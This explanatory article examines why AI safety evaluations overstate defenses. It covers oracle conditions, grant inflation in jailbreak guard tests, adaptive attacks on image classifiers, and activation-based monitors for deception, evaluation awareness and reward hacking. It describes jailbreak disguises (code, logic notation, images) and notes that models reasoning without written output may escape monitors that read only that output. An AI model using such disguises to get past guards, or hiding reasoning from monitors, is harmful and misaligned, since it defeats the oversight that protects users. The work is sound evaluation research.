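# From Diagnostic Safety Results to Deployable Mitigations in AI

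## What is the difference between diagnosing a safety problem and fixing it?

Developers protect AI systems with several kinds of safeguards. Some make image classifiers resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Others aim to stop jailbreaks, which are inputs a user writes to get a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse, or prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material a model reads that make it act against its user's intent. Watermarks are hidden signals in AI output that let a matching detector recognize it later. Researchers often test these safeguards under easier conditions than those of real use. A well-designed test can therefore give a correct result for a safeguard that protects almost nobody, and it is misleading to cite that result as evidence of a working defense.

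### An invented filter

This example and its numbers are invented. A company runs a chatbot behind a guard model, a separate classifier that reads incoming messages and blocks those it judges harmful. To test the guard model, engineers take 100 known jailbreaks from public collections. Some hide the harmful request in a cipher, some present it as role-play, and some translate it into a rare language.

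In the labeled test, the engineers add a note to each message that names the trick it uses, and the filter blocks 95 of the 100. In the unlabeled test, they leave out the notes, and the filter blocks 70 of the same messages. For the adaptive test, they hire skilled testers, show them how the filter works, and give them a week to rewrite the 100 messages. The filter blocks 20 of the rewritten messages.

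| Test | What the filter receives | Attacks | Blocked | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled | Message and a note naming the trick | 100 old jailbreaks | 95 | 5% |
| Unlabeled | Message only | The same 100 | 70 | 30% |
| Adaptive | Message only | 100 rewritten to beat this filter | 20 | 80% |

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The last column assumes that the chatbot answers every request that reaches it, but real chatbots refuse many harmful requests on their own. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) points out that published figures usually combine these refusals with the filter's. A low attack success rate therefore does not show that the filter stopped the attacks.

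The labeled test is an oracle condition, a test setting that gives a defense information it would not have in use. Here that information is the note, which real attackers would not provide. The labeled and unlabeled tests are both static, meaning they use a fixed set of attacks collected without regard to the defense. The hired testers used adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned against the defense being tested.

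Each figure depends on a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The hired testers want a harmful answer, know how the filter works, and can send any text they like for a week, but they cannot alter the filter or the chatbot. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. A threat model should also list what the system does not protect against, a point that Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) carry over from computer security to AI in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*.

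The engineers also send the filter 1,000 harmless messages, and it blocks 30 of them. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases a safeguard wrongly flags or blocks, is 3%.

The figure of 95 is a diagnostic result, a finding that locates a weakness or shows what is possible under stated test conditions but does not show protection in use. A deployable mitigation is a safeguard shown to reduce harm using only the information, time and money available in use, against people who adapt to it. Only the adaptive test is evidence that the filter meets this standard, and the evidence is modest, since the filter stopped one in five attacks by informed testers who had a week.

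### Why researchers idealize on purpose

The labeled test is useful for deciding whether a fix is worth building. Suppose the company is considering a second classifier that would guess the trick and write the note automatically. Before spending months on it, the engineers can use the labeled test to find out in an afternoon how much it could help at most. On these messages, even a perfect guesser would lift the filter from 70 blocks to 95. If the labeled test had produced only 72 blocks, they could have dropped the project. The 95 is a useful upper bound, but it applies only to these 100 messages.

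The same two numbers identify a cause, because only the note differs between the tests. The filter blocked 25 more messages with the note, so it can often judge a request correctly once it is told the name of the trick. Its weakness is in spotting tricks. Getting better at that would not stop the 5 messages that get through even with the note.

*BehaviorBench* (2026), a benchmark from outside safety research, makes this kind of reasoning explicit. It measures how well models predict people's market decisions from their past behavior. Its appendix reports oracle experiments that estimate how much room for improvement remains and separate two kinds of failure, though it expressly does not propose them as deployable methods. Sometimes the useful evidence exists but the model's input presents it badly. In other cases the decision depends on things that no input contains, such as hidden constraints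 or unobserved timing. The first kind of failure calls for a better input format and the second for new data, so an artificial experiment is worth running to distinguish them.

An easy test can also rule an idea out with little effort, because an idea that fails under easy conditions will fail under harder ones too, though passing doesn't show that it will succeed there. Much research on adversarial examples lets the attacker change an image only slightly, for instance by changing no pixel's value by more than a fixed amount. Carlini and colleagues concede that this threat model is highly limited and matches real threats imperfectly. They still defend it because a model that cannot resist even these small changes will almost certainly fall to a realistic attacker, although a model that resists them may fall too. Carlini and David Wagner had earlier tested some defenses against an attacker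 unaware that any defense existed, only to show that the defenses failed even then. They later regretted not stating that purpose explicitly, and Carlini and colleagues discourage others from citing the work to justify testing against such an attacker.

Medicine calls these two sorts of test explanatory and pragmatic trials, terms that *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?* credits Schwartz and Lellouch with coining in 1967. An explanatory trial tests whether a treatment can work by giving it under close control to a narrow group of patients who are likely to respond. A pragmatic trial tests whether it does work in practice, with a wide range of patients under ordinary clinical conditions. *The value of the pragmatic-explanatory continuum indicator summary wheel* adds that many trials have features of both. Many AI tests do too. For example, the company's unlabeled test gives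 the filter realistic inputs but doesn't realistically represent the people attacking it.

All of these tests are sound for what they measure, but it is a mistake to use their results to answer a different question. The invented filter judges 95 in 100 messages correctly once it has the name of the trick. That result doesn't show how many attacks it will stop next month, though a customer who reads the 95 in a brochure will assume that it does. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the general point about red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. A measured harm rate depends on the model, the procedure for drawing out harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the way of sampling. A change in any of the last four can move the number while the model stays the same, just as the invented filter's result moved between 5%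 and 80% with no change to the filter.

Kaur sets three conditions for using a test to predict how a system will behave in deployment. The test needs enough trials, its inputs must represent those the system will receive in deployment, and a pass must reflect a general property of the system rather than skill at that one test. The company's notes break the second condition. Its old jailbreaks put the third in doubt, because the filter's makers may well have trained it on the same public collections.

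The company's 95 differs from protection in deployment in what information the defense can use, how hard the attacker tries, and what the safeguard costs.

### What the defense is allowed to know

A note naming the trick is a crude oracle condition, and most readers would notice it. Zhang and colleagues describe one that is easier to miss. An attacker disguises a harmful request, for example as code for the model to complete. The researchers who built the test still have the plain request, because they needed it to make the disguised version. If the defense runs its own internal check, the test software may feed the plain request into that check. A deployed defender receives only the disguised version. If the plain request were available too, the attack would already have failed. For one guard model, the choice between the two texts changed the measured attack success rate by 24 to 47 percentage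 points.

A reader who checks only whether the attacks were strong will miss this problem, because it can occur without any change to the attack. A better check is to ask, for each piece of information the defense receives, who would supply it in ordinary use. The attacker would supply the disguised message, but nobody would supply the note.

### How hard the attacker tries

*AlcaTRAz* (2026) proposes a defense that works on the text of the prompt. It sorts attackers into three types by what they know: those unaware that a defense exists, those who know there is a defense but not the particular rule it applies, and the strongest, who know the rule and can tune attacks against the whole defended system. The experiments use fixed attacks and, by the paper's own account, directly test the defense only against unaware attackers. The paper claims no robustness against the strongest type.

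Carlini and colleagues call resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient". The designers of these attacks tuned them against older defenses, so they may fail against a new defense for reasons that have little to do with its strength. A small adjustment may be enough to make them work again.

Whether a defense holds also depends on how much effort an attacker can spend. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish attackers with full access to a model's internals, attackers who see the scores it gives to possible outputs, and attackers who see only the finished output. They assume all three have plenty of computing power, because they want to learn whether a defense works at all, not how hard it is to break. They argue that a defense that a cluster of ordinary processors can defeat in 24 hours shouldn't be compared to a cipher whose security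 rests on computations beyond current technology.

Attackers can also improve their odds by trying repeatedly. Suppose each try at the invented filter has an independent 30% chance of success, as in the unlabeled test. Someone who tries five times then has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of getting through at least once. Even at the 5% success rate from the labeled test, someone who tries twenty times has about a 64% chance.

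An attacker can also change the form of the attack. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) examines defenses that process a model's input, and finds that results on single messages did not predict results on longer conversations for any of the six models in the study. Testing a defense against one form of attack therefore may not show how well it handles another. The paper recommends that anyone about to install such a defense first write down the assumption it relies on.

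### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security engineers have a standard rule that a defense should hold even when the attacker knows its design, so a tester should let the attacker know it. The rule is called Kerckhoffs's principle, after the linguist August Kerckhoffs, who set it down for military ciphers in 1883. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives its exact form, in which the security of a cipher must lie only in the choice of its keys. Designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge, though they do not have to publish it.

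Assuming that attackers know a system's design can seem unfair to the defender, since they often don't. *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (Shannon, 1949) calls this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", and realistic in the long run, because users must expect the enemy to discover the system eventually. A test that gives the attacker too much knowledge can only understate the defense, and a defense that survives it should also survive attackers who know less. An oracle condition is also an idealization, but it can overstate the defense by giving it too much knowledge, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the defense will work in use.

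The principle allows some secrets. Carlini and colleagues ask that a secret be easy to replace if it leaks and impossible to extract by querying the system. Random numbers that the defense draws afresh for each input meet both conditions. If the defense instead adds the same random value to every output, an attacker can recover that value by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. The invented filter's behavior doesn't qualify as a secret either, because anyone with an account can send messages and see which ones it blocks.

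Hall and colleagues grant that hiding a system's design can slow attackers, who must first work out how it operates, but they object to relying on secrecy because doing so creates a false sense of security. Weak filters also do some good. The company's filter stops 70 of 100 jailbreaks copied from public lists, and many attackers only copy. Nasr and colleagues, whose tests are hard on filters of this type, still consider them a useful but limited part of a broader defense because they block some unsophisticated attacks. The company can make the same limited claim for its filter, provided it says which kind of attacker it has in mind.

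### What the safeguard costs in use

A filter that blocks every message has an attack success rate of zero, so Zhang and colleagues hold that a safety figure can't be interpreted without the matching figure for harmless requests.

A small false-positive rate can also mislead, because harmless messages usually far outnumber attacks. If the invented chatbot receives a million messages a day and 1,000 of them are jailbreaks of the old kind, the filter wrongly blocks 3% of the harmless messages, or 29,970, and correctly blocks 70% of the jailbreaks, or 700. About one blocked message in 44 is an attack. The company could set the filter to block more, but the successful attacks that remain may look innocent. Nasr and colleagues found many prompt injections of that sort, which detectors could not have flagged without a significant rise in false positives.

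Mitigations can have drawbacks besides refusals. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a jailbreak defense should withstand adaptive attacks, avoid needless caution, run efficiently, and work with the full range of current language models. A defense that queries the chatbot five times for every message may do well in a study but be too expensive for a free service.

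The acceptable loss of ordinary performance depends on the setting. Carlini and colleagues note that where attacks are very unlikely and an error under attack does little harm, any loss of ordinary accuracy may be too much. A company whose chatbot could help someone build a weapon might accept the 30,000 refusals. It would also have to continue testing, because attackers keep learning after release. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) recommends that developers justify the claim that their safeguards meet the stated requirements and will keep meeting them.

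## How can a test give a defense information it will not have in use?

A benchmark record may contain the harmful request in plain words, the disguised version an attacker would send, the name of the disguise and the correct verdict. In use, a defense receives only the disguised version. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues used systems that accept both text and images to measure how much receiving the plain request can change a defense's score.

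### Who refused, the guard or the model?

The simplest systems in the study have two parts that can refuse a request: a guard model and the chatbot itself, called the target model. Each message goes to the guard first. If the guard judges it harmful, the system returns a fixed refusal sentence and the target model never receives the message. Otherwise, the target model receives the message unchanged and may answer or refuse.

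The same message can't produce both a block and a refusal by the target model, so researchers can count the two separately. They find the blocks by searching the stored responses for the exact fixed sentence. A second language model, acting as judge, then counts refusals among the other responses. Neither step requires rerunning the experiment. The guard's share is the number of blocks divided by the total number of blocks plus refusals by the target model.

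Zhang and colleagues put WildGuard, a guard model that accepts only text, in front of two openly available target models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. Each test used 100 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Some tests disguised the requests in one of two ways. The code disguise is a prompt to complete an unfinished Python program that has the words of the request scattered through it. The logic disguise restates the request in the symbols of formal logic.

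| Setting | What WildGuard receives | Blocks by WildGuard | Refusals by the target model | WildGuard's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | A harmless placeholder, because the request is in a picture | 0 | 91 (InternVL3), 36 (Pixtral) | 0% |
| Disguised text | The disguised request, as sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| Plain request supplied | The request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

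In the image setting, the attacker turns a request written in ordinary words into a picture and sends it with the text "Answer the question shown in the image." WildGuard had blocked all 100 of these requests as text, but it never receives the pictures, so it blocked none of them, nor any of 200 harmless requests sent the same way. The system still looked fairly safe when InternVL3 was the target model, because InternVL3 refused 91 of the 100 requests by itself. When Pixtral was the target, 59% of the attacks succeeded with WildGuard, compared with 60% with no guard. GuardReasoner-VL, a guard that accepts images, reduced the success rate to 2%.

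Attackers can choose to send a picture or a disguised text, so both of those settings can occur in real use, but the setting with the plain request can't. Its effect is clearest for the code disguise on InternVL3. When WildGuard received the disguised text, it blocked 28 requests and the target model refused 34, so WildGuard accounted for 45% of the refusals. The attack success rate was 48%. (These counts add up to more than 100 because the judges marked 13 responses as both refusals and harmful.) When WildGuard received the plain requests instead, with the attacker's messages unchanged, it blocked 98, the target model refused one, and the attack success rate fell to 1%.

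The paper emphasizes that a results table would describe all three settings identically. But the jump from about 45% to 99% is better evidence than the image comparison, because only the text supplied to WildGuard changed. The image setting differs from the disguised-text setting in more than one way, since the requests in pictures had no disguise.

### Grant inflation

Zhang and colleagues say that a test "grants" the plain request to a defense. They call the resulting overstatement of the defense's effectiveness grant inflation. It equals the attack success rate when the defense receives only what the attacker sent, minus the rate when it receives the plain request. For WildGuard in the case above, grant inflation is 48 minus 1, or 47 percentage points.

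One example involves ECSO ("Eyes Closed, Safety On"), a defense for models that accept images. ECSO first lets the target model answer the request. It then gives the model the request and that answer and prompts it to judge whether the answer is harmful. If the model judges it harmful, ECSO has the model describe the image, removes the image, and prompts it for a new, harmless answer to the request based on the description.

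The version of ECSO in the study runs these checks only when a message includes an image. The researchers therefore attached an irrelevant image, containing a line of text about a mountain landscape, and measured how far the attack success rate fell compared with the same message without an image. A blank white image lowered the rate about as much, so ECSO was not finding something useful in the image.

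On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the code disguise, the attack success rate fell from 68% to 5% when ECSO's checks received the plain request. That 63-point drop was the largest in the study. When the checks received only the disguised text, the rate fell by 3 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% interval ran from a 13-point fall to a 7-point rise, so the result doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

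The researchers had collected the two results on different days, and companies change their hosted models without notice, so they repeated four combinations of model and disguise, running both versions of the test in a single campaign. The benefit rose from 3 points to 11 but was still not significant. The inflation across the four combinations was 23 to 49 points, compared with 33 to 60 the first time. Changes in the models explain some of the original gap but not most of it.

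Without the plain request, ECSO still reduced attack success by 15 to 27 points in three of the seven combinations on hosted models. In one of those three, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the logic disguise, it did slightly better without the plain request than with it. The other six of the seven combinations showed inflation of 18 to 60 points.

### Where the extra text enters

The researchers next supplied the plain request to three defenses that use it at different points. WildGuard uses it to decide whether to block. ECSO uses it in its later checks and when it writes a replacement answer. SemanticSmooth rewrites an incoming message in several ways, has the target model answer each version, and chooses among the answers by majority vote. It uses the plain request only in the vote, after the target model has written every answer.

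| Defense | Where the plain request enters | Attack success with the plain request | Attack success with only the disguised text | Inflation across all four combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | The decision to block | 1% | 48% | 24 to 47 points |
| ECSO | The later checks and the replacement answer | 12% | 48% | 12 to 36 points |
| SemanticSmooth | The vote among finished answers | 3% | 2% | −3 to −1 points |

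The two attack success columns cover the code disguise on InternVL3, and the last column covers both target models and both disguises. For SemanticSmooth, supplying the plain request changed 96 of the 100 final responses on InternVL3, so the extra text reached the defense. The text changed which answer won the vote but almost never changed whether the winning answer was harmful.

A fourth defense, SAGE, can't be helped this way. It wraps safety instructions around the incoming message and passes the whole text to the target model, so supplying the plain request would replace the attack.

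These defenses differ in many ways besides where they use the text, so comparing them can't alone show that position is the cause. To isolate position, the researchers supplied the plain request to one step of ECSO at a time. They had preregistered the prediction that the step judging whether an answer is harmful would matter most. Supplying the request to that step made no significant difference, and neither did supplying it to the step that describes the image. Nearly all the effect came from the last step, in which the target model writes its replacement answer. With the code disguise, supplying the plain request only to that last step lowered attack success from 48% to 30% on InternVL3 and from 52% to 26% on Pixtral.

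The plain request had therefore replaced the attack with an undisguised question in the final prompt, without making ECSO better at detecting attacks. As a result, the test scored ECSO on a different input from the one the attacker sent. This explanation also fits WildGuard and SemanticSmooth, but the researchers tested it directly only in ECSO. No single step had a significant effect with the logic disguise.

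They later repeated the whole comparison, and the three defenses ranked in the same order. The typical gap changed by 3 points, but one of ECSO's gaps shrank from 23 points to 10, so the order is better established than the exact figures.

Someone choosing a defense needs to know how much it improves on having no defense. With the plain request, ECSO appeared to lower attack success on the two open models by 8 to 38 points. Without that request, the changes ranged from a 7-point fall to a 4-point rise, and none was significant. WildGuard's benefit shrank from 38–59 points to 9–20 points, but it remained significant in three of the four combinations.

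### How test code supplies the plain request unnoticed

A careful researcher can make this mistake by copying a defense's code faithfully. ECSO's reference code builds every step from a single field for the user's prompt. This works for undisguised requests, because the text the user sends is the same as the request the benchmark records. When an attacker disguises the request, the two texts differ, but the code still has only one field. If a tester fills it with the benchmark's version, the program runs normally and reports a lower attack success rate, and the output doesn't show that the defense was given the undisguised request.

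Zhang and colleagues looked for the same hazard in a widely used benchmark and in four other sets of test code. The benchmark stores the plain request and the attacker's text next to each other without marking which is which. One defense's code creates a field for the plain request but never uses it, so its results are valid, though a one-line change could make them invalid. Another defense checks only the target model's output, so the extra text cannot enter. A third program keeps the two texts in separate fields and documents what each is for, as the researchers recommend.

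The audit found no published result inflated by this problem. Zhang and colleagues measured the 63-point benefit themselves when they tested ECSO. The paper therefore claims "a structural hazard" with one realized instance, not a documented error across the field. The evidence shows that the mistake is easy to make and can be large, but nobody has yet shown how common it is.

### What a share of refusals leaves out

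The guard's share is the fraction of a system's refusals that come from the guard, so it doesn't measure how much harm the guard prevents. When the requests in the study were ordinary text, WildGuard blocked all 100 in front of both target models, giving it a 100% share in both cases. InternVL3 would have refused nearly all of them anyway, so the guard lowered attack success only from 5% to 0%. The guard made a larger difference for Pixtral, lowering attack success from 45% to 0%.

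The code disguise on InternVL3 shows the same thing on a smaller scale. WildGuard blocked 28 messages, but the attack success rate fell by only 9 points, from 57% with no guard to 48%. Most of the messages it blocked would have failed without it. A low share doesn't make a system unsafe either, since the target model may resist attacks well on its own.

The comparison of the three defenses covers only two fairly small open models and two disguises, and the researchers warn against applying its numbers to other systems. Language models did the scoring, though three other models from different companies gave the same direction and significance for every contrast. The attacks were also fixed, and weak attacks can make a defense look good even when it receives no extra information.

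### Thresholds and attack types

A tester can also leak information through the choice of threshold. Many guard models score each message and block those above a threshold. If engineers choose the threshold that works best on the test messages and then report results on those same messages, the filter has benefited from correct answers that it won't have in use.

Choosing a filter's cut-off after seeing the test scores can make the filter look better than it is. Suppose a useless filter gives random scores from 0 to 100 to one attack and one harmless message, and blocks any message that scores above the cut-off. With the cut-off fixed at 50, it handles half of the messages correctly on average. If engineers instead choose the cut-off after seeing the scores, they can get both messages right whenever the attack scores higher, which happens half the time. The rest of the time, they can block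 both messages or neither and get one right. The average rises to 75%, although the scores are still random. The advantage shrinks as the number of messages grows, and choosing the cut-off on a separate set of messages removes it.

Researchers can create a similar dependence by fitting the test data to the detector. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi and colleagues, 2026), which studies how attackers can make guard models reject harmless images. Shi and colleagues first removed any image that the guard under test already considered unsafe and regenerated prompts that caused a false alarm, so the false-positive rate before the attack was between 0.0% and 0.4%. The filtering made sense for that study because it ensured that any later false alarms came from the attack, but the resulting rate does not measure how often the guards block harmless messages in ordinary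 use. Without such filtering, Zhang and colleagues found that three guards blocked between 1 and 14 of 100 ordinary harmless text requests.

Knowing the type of attack in advance can help just as much. The invented company's filter got this information directly from the notes on its test messages, but a tester can supply it less visibly by choosing a defense or its settings to suit the one disguise in the test. The results for SemanticSmooth suggest how much such a choice could improve a test result. It cut attack success from 57% to 2% on InternVL3 and from 60% to 2% on Pixtral when attacks used the code disguise, but only from 39% to 30% and from 51% to 47% when they used the logic disguise. A team that knew every attack would use the code disguise could pick SemanticSmooth and report almost complete success, but a deployed system has to handle whichever disguise an attacker uses.

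A defense can try to infer the missing information. In *Recover, Decode, Reguard* (2026), some of the same researchers have a system decode a disguised message before a guard model classifies it. Decoding accuracy limits the system's performance, but a test can measure that limit fairly because the system starts with only what the attacker sent.

### Detectors that read a model's internal states

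A similar problem arises when the safeguard examines the model itself. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Developers want to use these to detect things the model doesn't write down, such as a plan to deceive or a suspicion that it is being tested. To train and test such a detector, researchers need examples where they already know what it should find, often because they planted it, but in use the detector matters most when nobody knows.

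An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. "Oracle" here means something that answers questions, not a test setting. Lin and colleagues (2026) use "jailbreak oracle" for an unrelated idea in safety testing. Zhang and colleagues avoided calling their own test protocol an oracle for that reason.

According to the AI company Anthropic, researchers train the oracle on existing yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a text expresses a positive sentiment. The oracle learns to give the known answer from the activations alone. Researchers also train it to predict the text just before or just after the point where they took the activation. This second task needs no hand-labeled answers, so it can use very large amounts of text. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports strong results, but only in "clean, controlled settings".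 Additional training had changed its test models' behavior in only a few narrow ways.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models on problems unlike their training data and found that many apparent successes came from what it calls text inversion. Much of an oracle's training rewards it for recovering words near an activation. When asked what a model is thinking, the oracle can recover those words and paraphrase them. The resulting answer may be correct, but it gives an investigator little information beyond what is in the visible text.

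The paper tested the oracle on three tasks where recovering nearby text would not help, and the oracle performed at or near chance on all of them. In one, it had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had written any of the answer, and it produced the same few numbers whatever the problem. In another, some models had changed an answer to please the user and then justified it without mentioning the user, and the oracle couldn't reliably distinguish these cases from honest reasoning. In the third, the model was given a logic puzzle with a key fact missing, and the oracle couldn't identify what was confusing the model.

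The oracle did better at explaining why a model had abandoned one line of reasoning for another. But when the researchers edited the text, the results suggested that its correct answers mostly repeated keywords near the activation. An oracle can also answer from its own general knowledge without using the activations, as happened when the researchers asked about topics that Chinese models censor. They recommend asking the same questions with the activations removed, since an oracle that still answers correctly is getting its answers from somewhere else.

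These are failures of particular released tools, and the paper describes them as fixable. The same oracles picked up real signals in tasks closer to their training. For example, when researchers subtly altered a model's activations, the oracles could detect the change before it affected the model's text.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) tested oracles on models trained to use a secret word internally without revealing it. An oracle trained on one of these models' activations became worse at finding that model's word, though training an oracle on the model it will inspect might seem an obvious improvement. The researchers could see the failure because they knew the word, but an investigator looking for an unknown secret would get only a wrong or vague answer.

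Other attempts to improve activation oracles have had mixed results. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training data and supplied activations from more layers of the model. They call the gains in capability "marginal", though the oracles became noticeably easier to use. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle's answer does not indicate how certain the oracle is. One remedy is to ask the same question several times and keep only answers that agree often enough. Someone still has to set that threshold, and checking it also requires cases with known answers.

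Another approach trains without labeled answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. A description scores well if the reconstruction is accurate. This doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, but the researchers found that the descriptions became more informative during training.

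Anthropic used this method when it audited its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention this. The researchers then checked these findings with independent methods, which matters because a plausible description could be an invention. They also tested the tool on a model they had deliberately misaligned, so they again knew what there was to find. Automated investigators equipped with the tool outperformed those without it.

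Some detectors look for one specific behavior. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal when a model cheats to earn a reward in training or testing. Goodfire built probes, small classifiers that work on activations, to detect this signal in real time. A probe has a narrower job than an activation oracle and its result is easier to check, but a model might cheat in ways that the probe's training examples didn't include.

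Developers have begun to use such tools despite these uncertainties, partly because the alternative, monitoring what a model writes, is becoming less reliable. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A monitor that reads only the model's written output may therefore miss more. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are "poorly understood".

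Lindsey argues that the growth of unwritten reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations. These monitors can already help catch problems that monitoring the model's outputs would miss, but his team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defense.

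## Why did so many published defenses against adversarial examples fail?

Extra information can make a defense look stronger than it is, and so can testing it against a weak attack. The problem of weak attacks has its longest record in research on image classifiers. Between 2016 and 2024, researchers re-tested dozens of published defenses against adversarial examples, and most lost much or all of the protection their papers had reported.

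### What a defense has to achieve

An image classifier takes an image x, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and gives each possible label a probability. Its loss, L(θ, x, y), is low when the model gives the correct label y a high probability. Ordinary training adjusts θ, the numbers inside the model, to make the average loss small.

An attacker adds a change δ to the image. Researchers usually set a budget ε and let no pixel change by more than that amount. For small color photographs the usual budget is 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to white. The worst the attacker can do to one image is the worst-case loss:

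> max of L(θ, x + δ, y), over every δ that changes no pixel by more than ε

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this quantity the target of training. Their objective is:

> min over θ of the average, over images x with labels y, of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization. If the worst-case loss for an image is low enough, no permitted change to that image can fool the model.

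An attack finds only one perturbation δ, and a better attack might find a more damaging one. A model's accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on its accuracy against the best possible attacker, so a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

Most attacks compute the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. They take a small step that raises the loss and repeat the process, keeping the total change within a set limit. A defense can stop this search by eliminating the small changes that fool the model. It can also leave those changes in place and spoil the gradient so that the attack doesn't find them, and the test score will look just as good.

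### Defensive distillation

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed training two classifiers of the same size, using the first network's output probabilities as labels for the second. During training, each network divides its raw scores by a constant, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. The second network skips this division once it is deployed.

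Defensive distillation cut the attack success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defense also stopped a second existing attack, but both tests were static.

That same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke the defense in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They slightly modified a standard attack and got the label they wanted on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. A month later, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) presented three new attacks that succeeded on every image they tried from both collections.

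A hypothetical classifier that takes a single pixel as input illustrates what went wrong. It labels the pixel "dark" when its value x is below 0.5 and "light" when x is above 0.5. Its score is s = 20(x − 0.5), and the probability it gives to "light" is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The attacker starts at x = 0.4, which the model correctly labels dark, and can change x by up to 0.15, enough to cross 0.5 and fool the model. At 0.4, the loss rises at a rate of about 2.4 per unit of x. The attacker follows this slope by increasing x and soon crosses 0.5.

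Now suppose the defender multiplies the raw score by 100. Every pixel value keeps its old label, and the boundary is still at 0.5. But the slope of the loss at 0.4 is now about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁴. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can't represent a positive number much below 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the slope to zero. The attack has no direction to move in and stays at 0.4, and the tester records a successful defense. An attacker can get the old slope back by dividing the score by 100 before computing the slope, or can try x = 0.55 without computing a slope.

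Researchers call this effect gradient masking, and distillation produced it in almost exactly this way. Training at a temperature of 100 and then dropping the division left the network with very large raw scores. Carlini and Wagner measured their average total size at 482, against 5.8 in an ordinary network, and found that most gradients rounded to zero. Papernot and colleagues had already reported that distillation shrank gradients by a factor of up to 10³⁰. They thought this was why the defense worked, reasoning that small changes to the image hardly matter when the gradient is small. In the one-pixel example, that theory holds at 0.4 but fails badly at 0.5.

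One further experiment separates the two explanations by showing that temperature affected the old attack but not the model's weakness. Raising the temperature from 1 to 100 cut the old attack's success rate on MNIST from 91% to 0.5%. With the new attack, temperature had no relation to how much an image had to change before the model misclassified it (a correlation of −0.05).

In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini (2018) compares such a result to replacing a broken cipher that shifts letters by 13 places with one that shifts them by 14.

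### Ten detectors

Because classifying adversarial examples correctly had proved hard, several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten such detectors from seven papers, using a stronger attack than most of those papers had used. They first ran the attack without accounting for the detector, then tuned it to evade the detector. Six of the ten did significantly worse than their papers had suggested even against the untuned attack, and none withstood the attack tuned with knowledge of how they worked.

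A detector that read the classifier's inner layers had caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of the altered images and also flagged 28% of ordinary ones. An attack tuned to evade the detector defeated it completely, with changes too small to see.

Another detector relied on a statistical difference between natural and altered digits. The difference arose because MNIST's makers centered each digit on a larger blank square, so the border pixels are nearly always zero. Attacks tended to disturb those pixels, but an attacker could leave them alone. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank border.

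The detector that came closest to working runs the classifier many times, randomly switching off parts of it, and flags an image if the answers vary. It still caught 60% of the altered images from Carlini and Wagner's first tuned attack, and they would have reported a working defense if they had stopped there. Instead, they worked out that the attack was optimizing a badly scaled quantity and rewrote it to fool many random versions of the network at once. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. It had to change CIFAR-10 images about five times as much as an attack on an undefended network, but the changes were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one of the ten detectors that was not completely broken.

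### Obfuscated gradients

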